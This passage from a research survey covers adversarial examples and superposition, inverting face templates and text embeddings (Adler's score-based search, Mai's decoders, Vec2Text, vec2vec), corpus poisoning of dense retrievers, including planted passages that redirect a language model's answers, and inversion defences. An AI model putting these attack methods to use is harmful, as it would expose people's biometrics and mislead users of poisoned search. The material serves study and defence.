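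They propose that correlations in the training data decide the arrangement. Features that often occur together would often interfere, so training pushes their directions towards being perpendicular. If the data contain no such correlations, many arrangements are equally good and each network ends up with one by chance. To test this, they trained ten networks under each of three conditions and compared all 45 pairs within each condition. Similarity in the table is the correlation between two networks' lists of cosines, with one cosine for each pair of classes, here for six classes in two dimensions.

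| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Occurs in pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes on a ring occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

This could explain the uneven transfer rates that researchers have reported since the first tests by Szegedy and colleagues. But pairing had much less effect in larger networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it raised the similarity only from 0.17 to 0.25, while the ring still produced 0.80.

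### From the linear network to image classifiers

A deep network has no single encoder W, so Stevinson and colleagues tested a weaker prediction on image classifiers. If an attack moves the last layer's activations from class s towards class t, it should also shift the logit of every other class c, by an amount proportional to

r_c = w_c·(w_t − w_s)

The prediction needs only the last layer's weights. The researchers compared it with g_c·δ, the shift that the logit's gradient implies for the actual perturbation δ. They left out the source and target classes because the attack determines those directly. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", as predicted.

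They trained vision transformers from scratch and inserted a narrow layer before the class scores. These results are for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with changes of up to 2/255 per colour value.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
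| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100. The geometry thus predicts side effects on the class scores better when the layer is narrow, but the class vectors alone don't show which pixels to change.

The last column doesn't fit the theory well. A network with as many activations as classes has little interference between class directions, yet the attack is almost as effective against it as against the narrowest network. Stevinson and colleagues interpret the nearly constant column as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures did fall as the layer narrowed. Crowding in the last layer also can't explain why the widest network is fragile. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers, or something else.

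A narrow layer is unnecessary if training itself compresses the representation. Weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks a network's weights, does this. When the researchers raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 in an ordinary vision transformer, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But at 0.1, the value they used in their other experiments, the class geometry predicted almost nothing about the attack.

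Networks trained from different random starts arrived at similar arrangements, with cat close to dog, for example. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between their tables of class similarities was at least 0.80. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a model already trained on millions of other photographs, its accuracy was close to 100%, the classes were about equally far apart, and their order differed from run to run. The networks trained from random starts apparently shared an arrangement because they had trouble telling the same classes apart. An attacker whose target is a fine-tuned version of a strong general model may therefore find no common geometry to exploit, at least among the class vectors.

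For larger networks the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and hardened versions of ResNet-18 and found that the hardened versions were easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But a network that encodes fewer things would also be easier to reconstruct. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features per image from 126 to 351. This is consistent with an attack that activates many unrelated features, but the increase could also occur because the autoencoder represents unfamiliar activations poorly. They acknowledge that nobody can yet directly change the superposition in a real network to measure the effect on its robustness.

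### Robust and non-robust features

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper answers an older one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations change patterns that really do predict the class. They treat a feature as a function f of the input, with labels y of +1 and −1. The feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] > 0

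so that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robust if this still holds after the worst permitted change to each input:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. The shape of a cat's ears might be robust, while a faint regularity in its fur might predict "cat" just as well but reverse under a change that nobody notices. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor the ears over the fur.

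The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered photographs so that a classifier would assign them to a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on this data still classified unaltered photographs with accuracy well above chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained features that real members of the class also have.

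The two accounts agree that successful perturbations have structure, and that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar things. They disagree about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the data, where the pattern is faint regardless of which network learns it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that encodes it perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle in one where it interferes with them.

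Some of the evidence for each account is hard to explain with the other. In the synthetic task, every input value is plain evidence for its class, so there are no faint patterns, yet compression alone makes the network vulnerable. The relabelling experiment is hard to explain by interference alone, because a new network with a different arrangement of features should then learn little from the perturbations that applies to clean photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks encode interfering combinations of individually useful features, but they didn't test this interpretation. Both mechanisms operate at once in the four-class example, where half of the attack's effect comes from genuine evidence for class 2.

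Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not as necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and they expect superposition to matter most in networks with limited capacity. Gorton and Lewis go further and consider that superposition might be the primary cause.

### If neurons are cleaner than expected

In late 2026, several researchers questioned how much superposition there is. Evidence for it had included neurons, the single units of a layer, that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such cases. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7%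 have two related jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of one type of neuron activation in another language model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. It also reports that some neurons are mixed.

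These findings weaken one argument for superposition, but mixed neurons and superposition are different things. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, describes three ways in which neurons can respond to several things without superposition. Superposition can also occur without mixed neurons. The vision transformer of Stevinson and colleagues has 1,536 neurons in each block, whose outputs go into a shared vector of 384 values called the residual stream. Even if each neuron had a single clear meaning, their output directions would have to overlap.

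Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would still have to pass through the narrow residual stream, so two features that never occur together in the data can have a strong connection between them. Ordinary inputs never use that connection, but an attacker could exploit it.

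All the evidence for clean neurons also comes from natural inputs and, in the work of Tigges and colleagues, mainly from strong activations. A perturbation that spreads its effect over many weak activations could matter even if switching them off does little harm on ordinary text. None of these studies tested adversarial inputs in this way, so they don't settle whether the formula's premise holds in the inner layers. They don't affect the premise at the last layer, where the classes outnumber the dimensions.

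### What an attacker would have to measure

With white-box access, the attacker can read the vectors wₖ from the last layer. The encoder is harder to describe, because a pixel's effect on the activations of a deep network differs from picture to picture. The attacker would need the table of these effects, J, for the picture being altered, and the formula becomes Jᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). That is the gradient of the gap between two logits, which backpropagation computes in one pass without any analysis of the geometry. For altering a single picture, the result of Stevinson and colleagues therefore explains the ordinary attack but does not improve on it.

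The geometry could help more with choices made before the attack. A targeted attack has to raise class k above every class, not just above class j, and the products w_c·(wₖ − wⱼ) indicate which third class c is likely to prevent this. To choose a surrogate, an attacker would compare each candidate's table of cosines between class vectors with the target's. Nayak and colleagues computed the same kind of table to produce data impressions. Without the target's weights, the attacker might estimate the target's table from its mistakes, since Stevinson and colleagues suspect that the arrangement of features in image classifiers reflects which classes the network confuses. However, their transfer rates come from the synthetic task, and it is unknown whether comparing tables would identify a good surrogate for a photograph classifier.

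In hidden layers, the attacker first has to find the feature directions with probes or sparse autoencoders, then intervene on them to confirm that later layers use them. Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary check on an image model with 768 activations per layer, using autoencoders with 49,152 features. When they replaced the activations of attacked images with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model still misclassified at least 98% of the images at three of the four layers tested, and 89% at the last. The autoencoder's features therefore preserve most of what makes an attack work, but the researchers didn't use them to calculate an attack.

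Interpretable neurons would make this step easier. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Anyone with the weights can look up that vector, and in the paper's tests such vectors steered a model about as well as directions found by training. An attacker could compute the overlaps between the vectors of neurons with known meanings without labelled examples.

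In language models, researchers have already used measured angles to predict failures. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, wanted to know which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong before running them. For a fact asked in Spanish, they take the fact's direction from the English version of the sentence and the language's directions from the main variation among Spanish texts. They first subtract the average of each broad group of inputs, because topic and type of prompt otherwise dominate the angles. The interference score for a combination is

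max over i of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j other than i

where a₁ to aₙ are the directions involved. Combinations with high scores had lower accuracy in a synthetic command language, in questions that take two steps to answer, and in recalling facts across languages. Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the examples to select the layer, so a user of the method would probably have to run some combinations first. The score ranks whole topics by risk, which suits an attacker who is free to write any input, but it gives no direction in which to change an existing one.

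## Inverting stored face and text embeddings

Face recognition and text search both compare embeddings, which gives an attacker a more direct route than a classifier's geometry does. The system treats any input whose embedding is close enough to a stored one as a match. An inversion method that turns embeddings back into faces or texts can therefore produce the adversarial input itself.

### What counts as a match

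When a person enrols, a face recognition system computes an embedding of their photograph and stores this embedding, which biometrics researchers call a template. When someone later claims to be that person, the system embeds the new photograph and accepts it if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings reaches a threshold. The threshold has to be low enough to allow for changes in lighting, expression and age. Operators usually set it by the false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

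*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested the face recogniser FaceNet. On one collection of photographs, a false acceptance rate of 0.1% corresponded to a cosine similarity threshold of 0.51. Two vectors with that similarity are 59 degrees apart, so an input can match without being close to the stored embedding. The attacker still needs some information about the stored face, because random guesses would almost never match. FaceNet's embeddings have 128 numbers, and in a space of that size fewer than one random direction in a hundred million lies within 59 degrees of a given vector.

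A dense retriever is a search system that embeds the query and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. It has no fixed similarity threshold. To appear in the top ten, an attacker's passage only has to be more similar to the query than the passage that would otherwise rank tenth, so the similarity it needs depends on how well the genuine passages match the query.

### Faces from match scores

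The first reconstructions of this kind are older than the term "model inversion". Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, showed that an attacker could recover a person's image using only match scores, without access to the face template. Several vendors had claimed in the early 2000s that nobody could recover an image even from the template itself. In Adler's attack, the attacker submits an image, changes it slightly and keeps the change if the score against the stored face rises. Adler credits Soutar and colleagues with this kind of search in 1999.

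The search combined eigenfaces, a set of basic patterns whose weighted sums approximate photographs of faces. Adler took the eigenfaces from one collection of photographs and the target faces from another, to show that the attacker doesn't need an accurate model of the target images. A talk from the same year, *Can images be regenerated from biometric templates?* (2003), reports that the search took 40,000 comparisons and that the results don't look much like the originals. Like other reconstructions that don't resemble the original face, they could still fool the recogniser.

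Encrypting the templates doesn't prevent this attack, because the system still has to compute the score. Adler recommended that systems answer only yes or no. In 2001, the BioAPI consortium, an industry group, had instead recommended rounding the scores, but *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) showed that rounded scores were enough for the attack to work. That result is a reason to doubt that the rounding Fredrikson and colleagues tested in 2015 would stop an attack adapted to it.

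The approach is still in use. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) also searches among eigenfaces without gradients.

### Faces from leaked embeddings

Mai and colleagues assume that the target system reveals only its decision and allows fewer than five attempts, which rules out a search with 40,000 comparisons. Their attacker instead has a stolen template and can run the recogniser on other images, for example after buying the vendor's software. The attacker trains a decoder on public photographs and their embeddings, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox did for classifiers. The decoder then turns the stolen template into a face in a few milliseconds or less on a graphics processor.

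The researchers compared each reconstruction with the photograph from which the stolen template was made, then with other photographs of the same person. LFW contains photographs from the web, and FRGC contains smiling and neutral faces in varied lighting. The last column shows how often FaceNet matched two real photographs of one person.

| Photographs | False acceptance rate | Threshold | Reconstruction matches original | Reconstruction matches another photograph | Real photographs match |
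|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.1% | 0.51 | 94.4% | 58.1% | 97.3% |
| LFW | 1% | 0.38 | 98.6% | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| FRGC | 0.1% | 0.80 | 73.8% | 38.4% | 94.3% |
| FRGC | 1% | 0.64 | 98.4% | 89.4% | 99.9% |

The comparison with the original photograph applies when the attacker uses the reconstruction against the system that leaked the template. If the person has enrolled again, or the attacker tries another system with a different photograph, the lower rates are more relevant. The paper's headline rate of 95.2% comes from a variant of the decoder that did slightly better against the original photographs and worse against others (53.9%).

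The choice of training images mattered more than their variety. On FRGC, reconstructions from a decoder trained on web photographs of 2,622 people matched the original 30.6% of the time at the stricter threshold, compared with 73.8% for a decoder trained on frontal portraits of 337 people. A generator supplied additional synthetic faces for both. Training the decoder to reproduce another network's activations instead of exact pixels also helped, raising acceptance against other LFW photographs from 37.1% to 58.1%.

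These rates come from conditions that favour the attacker. Mai and colleagues sent the images straight to FaceNet, so printing and re-photographing didn't degrade them. They also left attacks on a different recogniser to future work.

Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel took up both gaps from 2023 onward. They reconstructed three-dimensional faces from templates and showed the results to recognisers on screens and as printed photographs. To help with the reconstruction, they also used a different recogniser from the one that produced the template. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) connected embeddings to a large ready-made face generator through an adapter. This leaves the attacker with much less to train, as with the ready-made generators in class inversion.

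### Protecting stored faces

Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled version that changes completely if one character changes. Hashing doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of one person never give exactly the same embedding. A system can encrypt its stored embeddings, called templates, but it has to decrypt them for every comparison. It must therefore also protect the key, and an attacker may be able to steal a decrypted template during a login. As far as Mai and colleagues knew in 2017, almost all vendors stored templates unprotected, and a few kept them in special hardware, such as the secure chip area in an iPhone.

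Template protection schemes transform the embedding so that the system can compare two protected versions directly. Mai and colleagues considered the schemes of the time far from practical because better security severely reduced matching accuracy. Newer proposals include *SlerpFace* (2024), which moves embeddings along the surface of a sphere. Some tests of these schemes are rather weak. In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (2023), the attacker lacks full knowledge of the scheme and applies a decoder trained on ordinary embeddings to ones that the system has randomly rearranged. A harder test would let the attacker also collect protected embeddings of known faces.

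Presentation attack detectors check for signs that the camera is seeing a print, a screen or a mask. They could stop a printed reconstruction, but they would also turn away some genuine users. They don't help if the attacker can bypass the camera and insert an image directly into the system, and they don't stop someone with a stolen template from learning what the person looks like.

### How Vec2Text recovers a text

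Text is harder to reconstruct than a face because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be adjusted slightly. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Vec2Text, a pair of language models. The first model guesses a text from the target embedding alone. Vec2Text then embeds the guess with the encoder that produced the target embedding, and gives the second model the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them. The second model writes a corrected text, and the embedding and correction steps repeat.

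Vec2Text recovered 92% of texts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly, but it needs repeated corrections to do so. After a single correction, Morris and colleagues recovered 0% exactly in one test, and *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which repeated the test, found 1%. The embeddings of those imperfect texts still had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the target. A reconstruction can therefore get the exact words wrong and still be close enough to use as an input.

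*Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues, 2024) found two errors in the original experiment. Morris and colleagues had left out the last layer of the encoder GTR-base, and about half of their test texts also appeared in the training data. Neither error changed the result much. On texts absent from the training data, the original Vec2Text recovered 92.2%, and a version trained on the correct embeddings recovered 90.1%.

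Vec2Text recovers text less often when the kind of text is less familiar or the search is shorter. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained it on web passages for GTR-base and two commercial encoders, and allowed only five corrections. The table shows how often it recovered texts of 60 to 80 characters, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

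| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Many health questions have the same form, such as "What are the symptoms of", so a language model could predict part of them without the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run a test without the embedding to measure how much it contributed.

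### Text that a search system wrongly retrieves

Vec2Text can also produce texts for embeddings that did not come from any text. An attacker could use it for corpus poisoning, adding passages to a searchable collection so that the system returns them for unrelated queries. Corpus poisoning matters more now that language models answer questions from retrieved passages. In one test in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), planted passages containing an instruction changed 51% of GPT-3.5's answers when it received the top five results, and 67% when it received the top ten.

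Zhuang and colleagues wanted passages that would rank highly for many queries at once. If φ gives a text's embedding, the average similarity between a passage a and a set of queries is

(1/n) Σ φ(qᵢ)·φ(a) = φ(a)·φ_Q

where φ_Q is the average of the n query embeddings. The ideal passage therefore has an embedding that points in the direction of φ_Q, and Vec2Text can try to write it.

A passage that matches the average embedding of very different queries can't match each of them well. Suppose two queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A passage midway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so any genuine passage with a similarity of 0.8 outranks it. Zhuang and colleagues therefore grouped the known queries into clusters and made one passage per cluster. They compared the results with Zhong and colleagues' adaptation of HotFlip, an attack that uses the encoder's gradient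 to replace one token at a time. As an upper limit, they inserted the average embeddings directly into the index, without any text.

The target was GTR-base, which searched a collection built around real questions people asked Google. The table shows the share of new queries that returned at least one planted passage.

| Passages planted | Method | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
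| 10 | HotFlip | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 10 | Vec2Text | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 10 | Average embeddings | 20.6% | 57.5% |
| 100 | Vec2Text | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| 100 | Average embeddings | 49.3% | 86.8% |
| 1,000 | Vec2Text | 26.8% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 | Average embeddings | 77.9% | 98.0% |

With equal numbers of passages, direct optimisation did at least as well as inversion. But Vec2Text needs only queries to the encoder and takes 5 seconds per passage, compared with about 2 hours for HotFlip. Zhuang and colleagues considered 100 HotFlip passages too much computation. Training Vec2Text, however, takes about five days on the same kind of processor, enough time for 60 HotFlip passages, so it saves much time only for attackers who need hundreds.

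The limit set by the average embeddings may be unreachable for any method, because an average of many query embeddings need not be the embedding of any possible text. Vec2Text also learned only from embeddings of real texts. In the researchers' closest examples, the Vec2Text passage had a similarity of 0.85 with the average, compared with 0.96 for HotFlip. They later published the poisoning results separately in *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?* (2024) and concluded that the threat is serious "under certain conditions".

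*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* compared the two methods with its own, DIGA, on more collections. DIGA evolves passages by trial and error, without gradients. The table shows how often one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20.

| Collection | HotFlip | Vec2Text | DIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (questions to Google) | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 71.2% | 38.7% | 44.3% |
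| FiQA (finance) | 25.2% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 14.3% | 26.5% | 20.3% |

The paper describes DIGA as consistently better than Vec2Text, but the last row contradicts this. A second table gives 30.1% for DIGA and 28.6% for Vec2Text on SciDocs, so it is unclear which method did better there. On the other three collections, access to the gradient roughly doubled the success of inversion.

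That advantage disappeared when the attacker used a different encoder from the target's. When passages built on GTR-base for the medical collection were tested on another retriever, ANCE, HotFlip's success rate fell from 71.2% to zero and Vec2Text's fell from 38.7% to 9.2%. On a third retriever, all the methods stayed below 1%. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) also found that HotFlip passages transfer poorly, and *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) reports that passages from its own optimisation method transfer mainly between models of the same family. Vec2Text's passages read more like ordinary language, which may be why they keep a little of their effect.

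Some of HotFlip's measured success may also depend on inputs that an attacker couldn't submit. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* points out that some token sequences cannot come from any text, because the encoder's software would split the text differently. The HotFlip passage that Zhuang and colleagues print contains several padding markers, which a web page might not reproduce as intended.

All of these attacks were tuned to example queries, an approach that is unrealistic for systems that keep queries private, according to the reproduction of HotFlip. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) presents an attack that does not use example queries.

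### Inverting an unknown encoder

Vec2Text has to query the encoder during training and at every correction, but a thief who copies a database of embeddings may not know which encoder produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could translate such embeddings into the space of a familiar encoder. Its method, vec2vec, does not need paired embeddings of the same text. It learns to map the two spaces into a shared one, relying on similarities in how they arrange texts.

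In one test, vec2vec translated embeddings from the encoder Granite into GTR's space. The translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with GTR's own embeddings of the same texts, and 99% of them were closer to the correct embedding than to any other in the test set. The correct embedding's average rank was 1.19, compared with about 4,169 without translation.

The average similarity alone would have been misleading. When translating embeddings from Granite to another encoder, GTE, vec2vec reached an average similarity of 0.87, and optimal transport, a standard way of pairing two clouds of points, reached 0.85. But vec2vec identified the right text 95% of the time, while optimal transport never did. Embeddings of unrelated texts can evidently be quite similar in GTE's space, so a similarity of 0.85 may mean very little there, even though FaceNet accepts a face at 0.51.

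After translation, an attacker could apply an inverter trained for the familiar encoder, although translation errors would carry over into the text. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, a much simpler map. Hiding the encoder's name is therefore weak protection if the attacker has enough stolen embeddings.

### Protecting stored text

Zhuang and colleagues tested several protections on DPR, a retriever they trained themselves. Search accuracy is the share of questions for which one of the top ten passages contained the answer.

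| Protection | Search accuracy | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 43.0% |
| 256 numbers per embedding instead of 768 | 73.1% | 5.9% |
| Product quantisation, 768 pieces | 74.9% | 0% |
| Random noise | 73.0% | 0% |
| Secret multiplier | 74.8% | 0% |

(Another table in the paper gives 54.6% for the unprotected model.)

Noise still protected the embeddings when an attacker trained Vec2Text on noisy ones, which raised recovery only to 0.7%. How much the noise harms search depends on the encoder. The same amount barely affected searches with DPR, but Morris and colleagues had found that it badly damaged searches with GTR-base.

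The result for product quantisation is surprising. The method cuts an embedding into pieces and replaces each with a code for the nearest entry in a fixed list. With 768 pieces, each number gets its own code with 256 possible values. This should preserve the embedding almost perfectly, and search accuracy did stay the same. Vec2Text may have received the codes rather than the numbers they stand for. If so, an attacker who also stole the list could convert the codes back.

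The secret multiplier was −2.6. Multiplying every embedding by it makes each dot product 6.76 times as large, so the order of results stays the same. But it only reverses and stretches the vectors, so an attacker who rescaled them to their usual length would have just two directions to try. A secret rotation would hide more and also preserve the order. However, rotated embeddings look to an attacker like the output of an unknown encoder, which vec2vec is designed to translate, and a rotation is itself a linear map. Zhuang and colleagues did not test their protection against such translation.

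None of these transformations would do much against poisoning, because the attacker submits text and the system then embeds and transforms it. If a transformation preserves the ranking of genuine passages, it also preserves the planted passage's position in that ranking.

A defender can instead screen passages before adding them. One possible sign is high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts the text poorly. HotFlip's passages have much higher perplexity than Vec2Text's, so a filter would catch direct optimisation more easily than inversion. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tested a different check on incoming documents. Passages optimised with HotFlip had an average similarity of 0.77 with the target query, yet 92% ranked high enough to enter the results, and 67% passed the check.

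The same paper reports that fluent documents worked equally well when they repeated the query's wording and added a false claim. Their perplexity was no higher than that of harmless text. An attacker who knows the query therefore doesn't need inversion. Inversion is more useful to someone who has only the query's embedding or wants one passage to match many queries.

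## Defences against inversion and their cost in robustness

Protecting stored embeddings does not protect a classifier whose parameters an attacker can read. Its owner can change the training so that inversion recovers less about the people in the training data. Although inversion can help an attacker prepare adversarial inputs, measurements on face classifiers mostly show that defending against it does not make those inputs harder to build, and several defences that hide a model's features make the model easier to fool.

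### Hardened networks are easier to invert

The conflict first appeared in networks defended against adversarial inputs rather than against inversion. Adversarial training hardens a network by training it on adversarially altered images with their correct labels. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) inverted three classifiers of small colour photographs, two with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Their simplest attack started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient of one class's logit.

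Inversion took 3 steps to produce an image that an ordinary residual network labelled "bird", and 1,136 steps for a hardened network of similar design. The ordinary network's final image was full of repeated fragments and checkerboard patterns, while the hardened network's showed a single recognisable bird. The logits help to explain the difference. The ordinary network gave training images an average bird logit of 11, the hardened network's bird 21, and its own reconstruction 150. So it scored the recognisable bird higher than a typical photograph, but it scored adversarial patterns so much higher that the search ended at one of them. Hardening removes many such patterns from the search.

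The evidence is mostly visual and comes from three models. The hardened network also trained for twice as long as the ordinary one, and was more accurate on its training images (99.7% against 95.7%) but less accurate on new ones. It may simply have memorised more. Whether memorisation makes a model easier to invert became a central question in research on defences.

### Three kinds of defence

Some defences try to make a network's activations depend less on the details of its input. MID penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the training images and a late layer's activations, which measures how much the activations reveal about the image. BiDO adds two terms to the usual training loss:

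loss + λₓ Σ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λᵧ Σ HSIC(Zⱼ, Y)

Here X stands for the images, Zⱼ for the activations of layer j and Y for the labels. HSIC is a statistic that grows as two quantities become more dependent. The λₓ term penalises dependence between each layer's activations and the images, and the λᵧ term rewards dependence between the activations and the labels.

TL-DMI reduces the number of parameters that can hold private information. It starts from a network trained on public images, freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photographs.

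Other defences disturb the gradients that the attacker follows. Negative label smoothing sets the training target slightly above 1 for the correct person and slightly below 0 for everyone else, which makes the network overconfident and its scores less informative for the attacker's search. RoLSS removes a shortcut connection near the end of the network, because such connections let gradients flow back easily. Trap-MID trains the network to assign a chosen label to any picture containing a hidden trigger pattern, so the attacker's search finds the trigger instead of a face.

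### Testing the memorisation theory

The usual explanation for MID, BiDO and TL-DMI is that a model leaks because it holds too much information about its training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer tested this explanation in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, using classifiers trained to recognise 530 celebrities. They inverted the classifiers with Struppek and colleagues' attack, which uses a ready-made generator.

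TL-DMI and negative label smoothing lowered attack accuracy from 88% to 19% and 16% respectively, but left HSIC, the quantity that BiDO penalises, almost unchanged. BiDO itself slightly raised HSIC. With different settings, BiDO reduced HSIC from about 72 to 2 at the first of four measured layers, but attack accuracy was 82%, no lower than with the standard settings (78%). HSIC was back at 72 by the last layer. Later layers can't add information about the image, so HSIC seems to be a poor measure of that information.

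Next, the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a network could learn them only by memorising each photograph. Measured against the shuffled labels, its accuracy was 99.6% on the training photographs and 0.1% on new ones. Inversion failed completely, but each shuffled class mixed photographs of many people and so had no typical face to find. The experiment shows that memorisation isn't enough for this kind of inversion, but a different attack might still recover single photographs.

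Finally, the researchers deleted the same 97.8% of pixels from every photograph before training. The resulting network was 91.0% accurate, and the attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time. It succeeded 63.4% of the time against an undefended network that they stopped training early, at about the same accuracy. The remaining 2.2% was roughly 1,100 pixels, as many as in a 33-by-33 image, and the researchers' program had picked the most useful ones. The generator could fill in the rest. Mathematical guarantees that seem to protect the deleted pixels assume that the attacker lacks the kind of outside knowledge the generator provides.

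### Lower leakage and lower robustness

If memorisation isn't the cause, the kind of feature a network uses might be. Suppose hair brightness averages 0.75 in photographs of Anna and 0.25 in photographs of Ben, while a faint skin texture averages 0.505 for Anna and 0.495 for Ben. A hair classifier computes 10 × (hair − 0.5), and a texture classifier computes 500 × (texture − 0.5). Both give Anna a score of 2.5 and Ben −2.5. An attacker who uses a face generator to invert the hair classifier for Anna gets a fair-haired face. Inverting the texture classifier reveals almost nothing visible, because the texture varies little among realistic faces. But to reverse the classifiers' answers, the attacker has to change the hair brightness by more than 0.25 and the texture by only slightly more than 0.005.

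Torp and colleagues looked for this pattern by attacking the defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four adversarial attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four. At the usual budget of 8/255 per colour value, almost every network scored 0%, including the undefended ones, so the scores couldn't be used to compare them. They therefore used budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001, all smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit picture, which is about 0.0039. Saving the altered picture in such a file would round the changes away or enlarge them. The tests are not realistic attacks, but they measure how much a network relies on fragile features.

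The table shows results for ResNet-152 on the 530 celebrities.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack accuracy of inversion | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Negative label smoothing | 90.6% | 16.0% | 76.9% |

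In the first four rows, leakage and robustness fall together. Negative label smoothing is an exception, with little leakage and only a moderate loss of robustness.

The researchers fitted a formula that predicts leakage from ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the three attack budgets. For undefended networks and those with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, its R-squared was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. The fit is less solid than it looks because the formula has five coefficients and was fitted to 18 networks. The paper reports similarly close fits for the inversion attack of Qiu and colleagues, but its table lists an R-squared of 0.84 for that attack, and 0.63 with a plain linear formula.

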